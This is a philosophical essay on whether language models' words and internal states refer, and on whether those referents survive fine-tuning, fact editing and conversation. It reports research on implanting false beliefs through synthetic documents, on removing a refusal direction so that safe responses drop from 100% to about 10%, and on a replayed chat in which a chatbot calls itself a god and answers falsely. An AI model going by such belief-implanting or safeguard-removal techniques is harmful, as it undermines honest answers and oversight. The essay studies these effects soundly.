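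Consistency testing could be part of that work, but it wouldn't help Anna. She never has samples of both liquids to compare, so her judgements would stay consistent. Millikan has to accept that Anna could be confused for the rest of her life through no fault of her own. This seems less strange given that she can know, in Burge's way, that she is thinking that water is wet, and still not know which liquid her thought is about. At six, Joan could likewise know that she was thinking about what she called whales. To find out that they were different from whale sharks, she would have needed to ask somebody or visit an aquarium.

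## Whether the words and internal states of language models refer

Joan learned about whales from a book, and she could later go to an aquarium and look at one. A language model trained only on text cannot look at one, but it can still write that whales breathe air and suckle their young. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a sentence, or any internal state of the model that produces it, is about whales.

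A language model is a program that predicts text. It divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Successive layers of the model combine these vectors into new ones, and the final vectors determine how probable each possible next token is. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of human-written text. If it gives "breathe" a probability of 20 per cent after "whales come to the surface to", and "breathe" is the next word in the text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make "breathe" more probable there. The parameters are the billions of numbers that control how the model transforms vectors. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, for example by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the parameters to favour answers like the preferred one. After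 training, the parameters stay fixed, but the model computes new vectors for every text it processes. Its internal states are these vectors, or patterns within them.

Whether the word "whale" in a model's output refers to whales is a separate question from whether any of the model's internal states do. For example, the word "whale" in Joan's picture book refers to whales, although the book has no internal states that represent them.

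### The history of a model's words

The usual reason to doubt that a language model's words refer is that the model learns only which strings of symbols go together, and this doesn't determine what the symbols stand for. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this by imagining two castaways on neighbouring islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Its replies may be fluent, but it has never encountered a coconut, and it is hard to believe that its signals are about coconuts.

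Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this doubt with the ideas of Kripke and Putnam. In their example, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still told you something false about Peano, while the ants have told you nothing. As in Kripke's examples, Luke can refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If a model learns the name from the same text, its use of the name goes back to Peano too.

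Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, develops the argument by separating how a name first gets its referent from how people pass it on. A model with no contact with the world can't point to a baby and name him Obama. But people did that long ago, and the model only has to join the chain of users that they started. Koch thinks that training on their texts can achieve this. Put together, the argument is:

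1. A name or a word for a natural kind gets its referent from the history of its use, so a speaker needs no contact with the referent and no accurate beliefs about it.
2. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind.
3. A model that learns the words from this text continues those histories.
4. So the words refer to the same things in the model's output as in the text.

Mandelkern and Linzen consider the third premise the crucial one and don't claim to have proved it. They support it with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link with the world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day sends the message "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano. This is a good answer to anyone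 who thinks reference requires perceiving things. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, so he presumably also intends to use words as other people do. It is much less clear that a model intends anything.

### Does reference require intentions?

Kripke held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it as her source did. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, objects that a history of use alone doesn't meet this requirement. He therefore denies the first premise as Mandelkern and Linzen state it, though he accepts that a model's words could refer if it had such intentions or if reference didn't need them. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention could be very undemanding. A young child can follow her community's use of a word without being able to explain what a community or a referent is. They leave it open whether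 a model can do so.

Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words can refer anyway. He points out that Kripke's requirement on speakers' intentions has several readings. Someone who uses the name "Obama" might have to intend to refer to a particular man, who is in fact the man others call "Obama". She might only have to intend to refer to whoever others call "Obama". Or it might be enough that she doesn't intend to use the name differently. A model with no intentions would satisfy the last reading.

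Kripke's example of the man who calls his aardvark Napoleon fits that reading as well as the others, because the man intends to use the name differently. But the reading may make reference too easy. A simple program that shuffled the words of an encyclopedia would also have no conflicting intentions, and it would have got the name "Peano" from people who used it for Peano. If its words refer, then we learn very little about a language model from the fact that its words refer.

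Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of intentions. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intentions lie behind them, and that a model can't plausibly have such intentions. They also reject the externalist reply that we can simply assume the model defers to other speakers. When a New Yorker answers a question about getting from Jackson Heights to NYU, she relies on her implicit beliefs that "Jackson Heights" refers to a neighbourhood in Queens and "NYU" to a university. A model is trained throughout to predict tokens. So if it has any implicit beliefs, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, they are about the statistical relations between tokens, and if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

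Being trained only to predict the next word doesn't by itself show that a model lacks intentions about how to use words. Natural selection favoured Joan's ancestors for having children who survived, but it doesn't follow that all of Joan's beliefs are about reproduction. A system may come to represent many things in order to do what its training rewards. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) try to refute sceptical arguments about models, including the claim that they are only trained to predict the next word. Even if the argument from training fails, separate evidence would be needed to show that models have intentions about how to use words.

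New names are harder to explain without intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning from human text, but they think the idea faces a problem when a model refers to something new. Suppose a model finds a mistake in Joan's accounts and calls it "the Tuesday error" for the rest of the conversation. No earlier speaker has used this name, so its referent can't come from the training text. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name with a description, as Le Verrier may have done with Neptune. If a person introduced "the Tuesday error", we would explain this by saying that she intended to name the mistake.

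### Oxygen, "here" and the people who read the output

Ostertag's other objection is a version of the qua problem. The history of the word "water" can explain why it doesn't refer to XYZ, but not why it doesn't refer to oxygen, because wherever speakers met H₂O they also met oxygen. Ostertag doesn't think deference to chemists would help, because they don't consistently apply the word only to pure samples of H₂O. A chemist will accept ordinary water for a warm water bath, but in some experiments she has to be strict about which isotopes the water contains.

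This shows that history alone doesn't determine what a word refers to, but that is equally true when Joan says "water". On Koch's division, the difficulty concerns how people first gave "water" its referent. Later speakers don't have to rule out oxygen again, whatever ruled it out then. So this objection doesn't distinguish models from people, though the objection about intentions may.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, grant that the argument from history works for a narrow class of words such as "Peano". They doubt that it extends to "democracy" or "love", which don't lead back to an object somebody once pointed to. What "here" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking and where, and a model has no obvious location. Models also process tokens rather than words. One tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and Baggio and Murphy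 doubt that such fragments have histories of use. This last point seems minor, because a typesetter also assembled Joan's book from letters that don't refer to anything.

Baggio and Murphy mainly disagree with externalism itself. Following Strawson, they hold that people, not words, refer. The marks in the sand and Luke's message give a reader the same kind of data, but we suspect Luke of meaning something by his message. On this view the first premise is false, for human words as well as for a model's. Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano contains errors, and that its summary of research on electrons is about electrons. They suggest that we might treat the character a model plays in conversation, rather than the model itself, as a member of the linguistic community. What the words refer to would then depend on how we interpret them, and the ants'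 sentence could be false in the same way if we chose to read it as a message.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the view that a model's words have meaning without relying on anything inside the model. Grindrod thinks we should test for meaning with theories of language rather than theories of mental content. In his later work, Gareth Evans distinguished people in a naming practice who know the name's bearer from those who merely pick up the name. A model could belong only to the second group, as all of us do with "Aristotle". Millikan holds that public words have their own functions, because people keep copying a word as long as using it tends to benefit speakers and hearers. A parent can read a chemistry textbook aloud to a student without understanding the words, and the words still have their functions. If a model's output counts as copying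 in this sense, its word "whale" could refer to whales even if none of its vectors did.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a language model's internal states, which are vectors, can be about the world independently of how people interpret them. They don't claim that a model with such states would understand language or have a mind. Their question descends from one that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI programs, which worked with symbols. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You could look up one string of characters and find another, but you would never get from the characters to the things they stand for. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of characters.

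Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning comes from the roles that internal states play in relation to one another rather than from reference, so models probably capture important aspects of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such relations may be enough for words like "and" but can't connect a state with anything outside the system.

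Their own argument applies teleosemantic conditions to models:

1. A state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying this information.
2. Some of a model's states carry information about things in the world.
3. Training selected some of those states for carrying it.
4. So some of a model's states represent things in the world.

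For the second premise, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people who write about the world leave traces of it in their writing. They describe events in the order they happened, as Caesar did with "veni, vidi, vici", and mention related things together. A model gets its information about the world through these writers, but most people get their information about enriched uranium the same way.

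*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that learns that "Paris" often occurs near "France" and "capital" has learned a pattern in what people write about the world, not a pattern in the world itself. The model can't check a sentence against anything outside the text. But a pattern in text can still carry information about the world, just as a photograph of a thermometer carries information about the temperature. It is harder to say whether the function of the model's states is to track the text or the world.

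### What fine-tuning selects for

The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and it succeeds if its prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this from the further functions it can serve by predicting tokens, such as giving accurate answers. They think fine-tuning provides the clearest case. Suppose a model produces two answers to a question about whales, one mentioning lungs and the other gills. Judges told to prefer the more accurate answer choose the one that mentions lungs, and training makes similar answers more probable. Over many such comparisons, training keeps the internal states that help the model give true answers. Those states then have the function of carrying information about whales and the other subjects of the questions. They can keep this function even if the model gets some answers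 wrong.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should give models content they would otherwise lack, since they were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness doesn't determine whether its states have content. Even a simple animal can have states with content, and a complicated machine can produce impressive results without them. This seems right, but they still have to show that fine-tuning selects states for tracking the world.

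*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues on teleosemantic grounds that language models do not represent the world. It claims that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe. For example, if judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers, one true and one false in each pair, and mistake the false answer for the true one in 50 pairs, fine-tuning on their judgments trains the model to prefer the false answer in those 50.

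| What the model's states track | Agreement when the judges are right (950 pairs) | Agreement when the judges are wrong (50 pairs) | Total rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is true | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Which answer the judges believe | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Training rewards agreement with the judges, so states that tracked the judges' beliefs would do better than states that tracked the facts. Millikan's emphasis on the consumer strengthens this objection, because the parts of a model that use its internal states succeed in fine-tuning if the judges approve, even when the judges are wrong.

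Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' mistakes may follow no pattern a model could learn. Training could then do no better than to select states that track the facts. They could also point to Joan, whose parents corrected her according to their own beliefs about whales. It would be absurd to conclude that she was only ever thinking about those beliefs. But Joan also had learning mechanisms that evolved in creatures that had to deal with real animals and food. A training procedure has no such evolutionary history, so any further function probably has to come from the developers, who chose the procedure because they wanted true answers. Millikan allows that tools can get functions from their makers' purposes. But if the model's states get their function this way, a critic could fairly ask whether they are about the world independently of people, as Coelho Mollo and Millière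 want.

Even if the objection succeeds, a state that tracked the belief that whales have lungs would arguably still concern whales indirectly, because the belief is about whales. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats the whole model as a scientist's model of something, and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production that its makers have constructed. That leaves open whether the model's internal states refer to whales, since a whole model could represent a kind of text while some of its parts represented animals.

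The objection from human beliefs also depends on how developers train a model. If they reward a robot for picking up a cup, the robot succeeds only when the cup leaves the table. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2026 that developers now train some models on images, language and a robot's movements together, so training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully. They don't think cameras or robot bodies are enough by themselves. A model that learns only to match pictures with captions may represent only patterns in pictures and text. Adding an arm to a finished language model doesn't change what training selected its states for.

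### What prediction alone can do

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises every description. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Players take turns placing discs on the board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs.

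In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in the model's vectors that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. When they altered the vectors to match a board on which one of the opponent's discs was the player's own, the model's predictions changed to fit that board. So the model uses these states, which correlate with the board, to predict which moves are legal. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training selected these states because they tracked the board, and that the states are correct or incorrect depending on the actual position.

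The experiment is strong evidence about how the model works, but weaker evidence that its states are about something outside the text. In Othello, the moves so far determine the position, so a sceptic can say that the states are a useful summary of the moves, and would be just as useful if a computer had generated every game and no board had ever existed. Whales are different, because a text can be false about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and exact rules, and expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited areas.

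Another approach starts with structural correspondence, in which the relations among a model's states mirror the relations among things in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise holds that if reference arises in models, it will be because people's use of words to refer has left relational traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. Correspondence alone proves little, since the same structure can match many things. On a more promising proposal, a correspondence gives the states content if the model uses it in a way that explains its success at a task. Suppose a model's vectors for cities are arranged like the cities on a map, and the model compares distances between vectors to work out which of two cities is closer to Paris. If researchers moved the vector for Rome and the model's answers about Rome changed accordingly, that would be good evidence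 that the model was using the arrangement.

We would still have to say what the task was. If the task is to answer correctly, the model succeeds because its vectors correspond to the cities' positions. But if the task is to produce the words that people usually write, a correspondence with patterns in their writing would explain the model's success just as well. An exploited correspondence would make it much clearer how a state could represent a city, but it wouldn't by itself answer the objection that training selects for patterns in text.

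### Identical models with different histories

Coelho Mollo and Millière make content depend on a model's history, so their account raises a version of the Swampman problem. If a programmer filled a new model with random parameters that happened to match those of a fully trained one, the two models would give identical answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the new model's states would nonetheless represent nothing until further training gave them functions. They also imagine a model that is only pre-trained but by chance ends up with the parameters of a fine-tuned one. Its states would lack any content that the fine-tuned model's states gained from fine-tuning.

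Nobody could find these differences by examining the parameters or vectors. This is less troubling in practice, because identical models normally exist only when someone has copied one from another, and Millikan's definition of proper function allows a copy to inherit functions from its original.

The history of selection might also give an internal state a referent that matches no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested in 2026 that models may track features of the world that help with prediction or reward but group things differently than we do. When a chatbot writes "whale", for example, the internal state behind the word might track everything that people write about in the style of a nature documentary. The word could still refer to whales, because the chatbot got it from people who use it to refer to whales.

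## Whether a model's states keep their referents as its information changes

Suppose one of a language model's internal states refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can change what the model has stored about the bridge by training it further, and they can examine its vectors before and after. They can't do this with Joan. However, we still have to work out which of their measurements are relevant to what the state refers to.

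The things that might have changed in Joan's concept have counterparts in a model. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes beliefs that a person has even when asleep from thoughts that are active at a given moment. In a neural network, he says, the weights (the model's parameters) would encode the lasting states, and the activations (the vectors it computes for a particular text) would encode the active ones. Weights and activations are both vehicles. The model's information includes the bridge's colour and location, and the model's dispositions are its tendencies to give certain answers.

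Chalmers adds that we can know which concepts are active in a system without knowing what it represents. The concepts of killing and of humans are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". Likewise, a model could use the same state for the bridge whether it places the bridge in San Francisco or in Seattle.

### A landmark in the wrong city

Suppose researchers train the model on thousands of invented guidebooks and news articles that put the Golden Gate Bridge in Seattle, until it answers "Seattle" when asked where the bridge is. In a more drastic version, the articles say that the Golden Gate Bridge is grey, opened in 1936 and connects San Francisco with Oakland, all of which is true of the Bay Bridge.

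| Account | Referent after the Seattle articles | Referent after the more drastic articles |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptivist (cluster) | The Golden Gate Bridge, unless location has most of the weight | The Bay Bridge |
| Causal-historical | The Golden Gate Bridge | The Golden Gate Bridge, which the articles misdescribe |
| Teleosemantic | The Golden Gate Bridge, if the state keeps the function it got from earlier training | The same, unless the new training has changed that function |

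On a causal-historical account, the answer depends on where the articles came from. If the researchers had taken real articles about the Bay Bridge and changed only the name, Evans would have some reason to say that the Bay Bridge was becoming the dominant source.

The teleosemantic answer is less certain. Coelho Mollo and Millière require training to select a state for the information that state carries. The Seattle articles carry no information about where the bridge is, and training on them only makes certain false sentences more probable. Seattle also has no such bridge for the state to refer to instead. So if enough of this training destroyed the state's old function, the state would probably refer to nothing. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards human beliefs. If it does, the state may never have been about the bridge itself.

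All three accounts are compatible with the model's answering "Seattle", so we can't tell from this answer which is right. Experiments can show whether a model combines a new fact with what it had already stored about the same subject. The results are evidence about how the model organises its information, much as Joan's willingness to combine two facts about whales is evidence about how she organises hers.

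### How far an implanted fact spreads

Early editing methods were meant to find the parameters that stored a single fact and overwrite them. Roi Cohen and colleagues designed a test called RippleEdits to check what else an edit changes. An edit should affect the fact's logical consequences and carry over to other names for the same subject, but leave unrelated facts alone. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the test to 100 edits about well-known subjects. On the few facts where researchers could compare two versions of an editing method, one model got a third of the logical consequences right and another got half.

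The test with other names is the most relevant to reference. If a model's answers started to place "the Golden Gate Bridge" in Seattle but still placed the bridge in San Francisco when a question used its Spanish name, the model would be like the astronomer with separate beliefs about Hesperus and Phosphorus, and the two names could still refer to one bridge.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared editing of this kind with two other ways of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 24 false facts, implanting them one at a time. The first alternative put the fact in a persuasive prompt. The second, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

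One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the fact in a prompt or trained on the documents usually gave answers consistent with it, but models with edited parameters often didn't. When the researchers told the models to doubt what they had learned, most beliefs from documents survived, but many from prompts did not.

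This is good evidence that training on documents can connect a new fact with what a model already has stored about ovens and bakeries. But the connection can be partial. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet called it false when researchers asked it to criticise a text. The model seems to have had conflicting information about one thing and used different parts of it in the two tasks, so the result isn't enough to conclude that "gravity" referred to different things in them.

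Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, changed the information given to a model without changing its weights for each new fact. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag containing its fact, and then put a new false fact in the tag. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

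They also estimated which words the model's middle layers were leading towards as it answered. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent when the tag contained a false fact. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as when the tag contained a true fact. However, the trained model gave up its new beliefs under pressure more readily than models each trained on documents about a single fact.

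If Sutradhar and Roger put the drastic description of the bridge in the tag, a descriptivist who counted all the information in use would have to say that the model's state referred to the Bay Bridge during that conversation and to the Golden Gate Bridge again in the next. It seems more natural to say that the state referred to the Golden Gate Bridge throughout, and that the model was wrong about that bridge during the first conversation.

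Implanting facts can also affect how a model treats unrelated names. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained chat models on documents that presented invented companies and AI systems as real. They then asked the models about names the training was not meant to affect, using questions of the form "Is Harry Potter real or fictional?", and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer.

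| Probability that the name is real (Qwen3-14B) | Before training | After training the chat model | After training the base model and adding the changes to the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner* | 3% | 53% | 18% |

Nutter and colleagues call this effect reality drift. Harry Potter didn't come to exist when the model started to treat him as real, so the name didn't acquire a real boy as its referent. A model's dispositions towards a name can change a great deal without any change in what the name refers to.

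### Reading a fine-tuned model with an old probe

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's vectors. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, a chat version and a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

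In the successors, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes still worked. In the base models, they scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 88 to 93 per cent of the time. In the successors, the rate was at most about one percentage point lower, and sometimes higher. A probe responds only to differences along its own direction, so a vector can change in perpendicular directions without affecting the reading.

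But the base models' probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in a second set. The probes may have been detecting alarming language as well as harm from the start. If so, their success in the successor models shows that some useful signal survived, but not that it was ever about harm alone.

Other probes do fail. Nutter and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, then used them on statements about whether various things existed. On Qwen3-14B, the probes' accuracy score fell from 84 to 65, where 50 is chance, after the chat model was trained on invented documents. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that a probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 with its training prompt, but between 0.16 and 0.73 with a version of that prompt adapted to a task. Adding meaningless padding of the same length lowered the scores similarly.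 So a probe may fail for reasons that have little to do with what a model has learned.

A failed probe shows that the vehicle has changed, or that the model now uses it differently. Suppose a state for the Golden Gate Bridge moves to a new direction, and the later layers adjust to keep using it. The old probe will fail, although the state may have the same function as before. Conversely, training could give a state a new function without changing its direction, and the probe would show no change.

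Researchers also look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and describes each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few of them. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built dictionaries from base models and found that these dictionaries described the chat versions' vectors nearly as well. But the same text often activated different features in the base and chat models. Where the two models' vectors differed substantially, they shared only 10 to 50 per cent of their active features.

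Galichin and colleagues then looked at how one chat model refuses harmful requests. They listed the 64 features that responded most selectively to such requests in the base model, and did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's 64 features controlled refusal. When they removed it, the share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10%.

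This is the best candidate here for a change of content, because fine-tuning seems to have given old features a new use. On a simple causal theory, a feature that now responds to harmful requests would be at least partly about them. On a teleosemantic theory, its content would depend on whether training kept the feature because it carried information about harm, which the experiment doesn't establish. Even if what one feature is about did change, it wouldn't follow that the model's word "bomb" had a new referent.

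A feature can disappear from a new dictionary even when the model hasn't changed, so failing to find an old feature after fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning removed it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features, although they differed only in their random starting point. Using a stricter matching method, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) matched fewer than 4 per cent.

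Similar patterns of activity don't show that two states have the same content, as Fodor and Lepore objected to Churchland. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise this objection to the claim that similarities in how large models arrange their vectors show that the models are converging on a shared picture of reality. They argue that researchers must also find out which parts of a model use a state and how that use contributes to success. The same applies when we compare a model with an earlier version of it.

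### Changes within one conversation

A model's activations can change surprisingly fast during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026) looked for a direction in the vectors of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They measured the margin by which true answers scored higher than false ones along this direction. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one scores −2, the margin is 5. If the scores become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the false answer is now classified as true.

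They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, and the margin became negative. This suggested that the direction tracked which answer was appropriate, not which was true. They therefore found a new direction that worked both on ordinary days and on opposite day. This direction also reversed when they replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margins reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

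In another replayed conversation, two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the model switched between the two parts. Science fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's vectors adapt to the role it is playing, and they don't take the flips as evidence that its underlying knowledge changed. They tested only a few conversations and did not establish that the direction causes the answers.

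None of this suggests that "chakra" changed its referent halfway through the conversation. We call the later answers wrong because we take them to be about the same things as the earlier ones. It is less clear what the direction represents. Perhaps it represented truth at first and something else later. Or it may have represented all along what the current speaker would assert, in which case its content never changed and the researchers' label was wrong. To decide between these, we would need to know how the rest of the model uses the direction.

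### Profiles of associated information

Joo Yull Rhee gives stored information a larger role in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can connect a model's words with things, but thinks this leaves out how the model selects the right information in context. He therefore explains reference by a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and ways of accepting correction that lets speakers converge on the same thing. The profile for "Golden Gate Bridge" includes the bridge's city, appearance and history. People's profiles also draw on perception and personal memories, which Rhee thinks models lack.

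Profiles are most helpful when a word has several possible referents. A model that reads "Paris" in a sentence about Texas ranchers needs the surrounding information to tell that the sentence isn't about the capital of France. But the information used to select a referent need not be true of it. After the Seattle articles, the model's profile of the bridge contains a serious mistake. If the profile must fit the bridge, enough such mistakes would change the referent, as they do for a cluster theorist. If the profile only has to lead back to the bridge through people's use of the name, that chain of use still mostly determines the referent. Rhee says he is extending the externalist view, which fits the second reading better.

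A profile also includes how a speaker responds to correction. If a model answered "Seattle", then accepted a correction and updated its other answers about the bridge, it would be treating the old and new information as about the same thing. That would be evidence of continuity that a list of its beliefs couldn't provide.

### Systems with notes and tools

Many AI systems combine a language model with a searchable store of documents, a memory of past conversations and programs the model can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system or a process that runs through several tools over time. They suggest that different parts may get their contents in different ways.

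Suppose an assistant's weights store the bridge's true location, but somebody has saved a note that it is in Seattle. The assistant retrieves the note and answers "Seattle". Changing the note would change the answer without changing any weights. The note refers to the bridge because its author used the bridge's name, whereas the model's state would get its referent from training. Like Joan with her two books, the system can notice the conflict only if it treats the note and the state as being about the same thing.

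The assistant usually finds notes by matching names or similar passages, and it can retrieve the wrong one. If it retrieves a note about Paris, Texas, while answering a question about Paris, France, it will combine facts about two cities. One such mistake needn't change what the model's own state refers to. But if the system saved the combined answer and kept relying on it, its record would resemble one of Millikan's equivocal unicepts, even if the model's state and the original notes each referred to only one city. So there may be no single answer to what the whole system is thinking about, although we can say what each part refers to.

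### When a goal outlives its world model

In all these cases, a system's information about a thing changes, but an agent can also replace its whole way of dividing up the world. De Blanc (2011) considers this possibility for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can no longer use its goal to rank states of the world.

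The agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own sensor readings, since these would be the same in any model. De Blanc rejects this because we want the agent to change the room, not the reading on its thermometer. He proposes translating the goal by matching states of the new model with the states of the old one that behave most like them. The translation should preserve, as closely as possible, what the agent would observe in each state and where each action would take it.

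In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the middle locations look alike. It then learns that there are five locations. The table shows how de Blanc's program matched the new locations with the old ones. The last column applies his figures to a different goal, standing at the old third location.

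| New location | Old location it matches | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the old third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left-hand end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right-hand end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates easily because the agent sees the same thing at the right-hand end in both models. The goal in the last column is harder to translate because the third location in the old model was both one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the new model, location 4 is one step from the right-hand end, and location 3 is two steps from the left-hand end. De Blanc's method favors location 4, but nothing in the new model shows that this is the place the agent had in mind. An externalist would ask where the agent was standing when it acquired the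 goal.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a more descriptivist solution. The designer describes what matters, and the agent looks for whatever matches that description in its learned model. This lets designers set a goal before they know what the model will contain. But the description can fit the wrong thing, as Joan's early beliefs about whales did. If a designer wanted to protect whales and specified enormous sea creatures with gills, the agent would protect whale sharks.

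A better model may also contain nothing that obviously matches a concept in the old one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which describe tables and chairs rather than atoms and quarks. An agent could keep such a model alongside a more detailed one, but would need to know how they correspond. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between the hidden variables of two models, assuming that both make the same predictions about what the agents can observe. An agent usually changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction, so the guarantee may not apply when it is most needed.

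If externalists are right, the agent's goal may have been about the same quantity all along, just as Joan may always have been thinking about whales. Its designers would then know what a correct translation has to preserve. But the agent could still fail to recognise that quantity in its new model and pursue something else.
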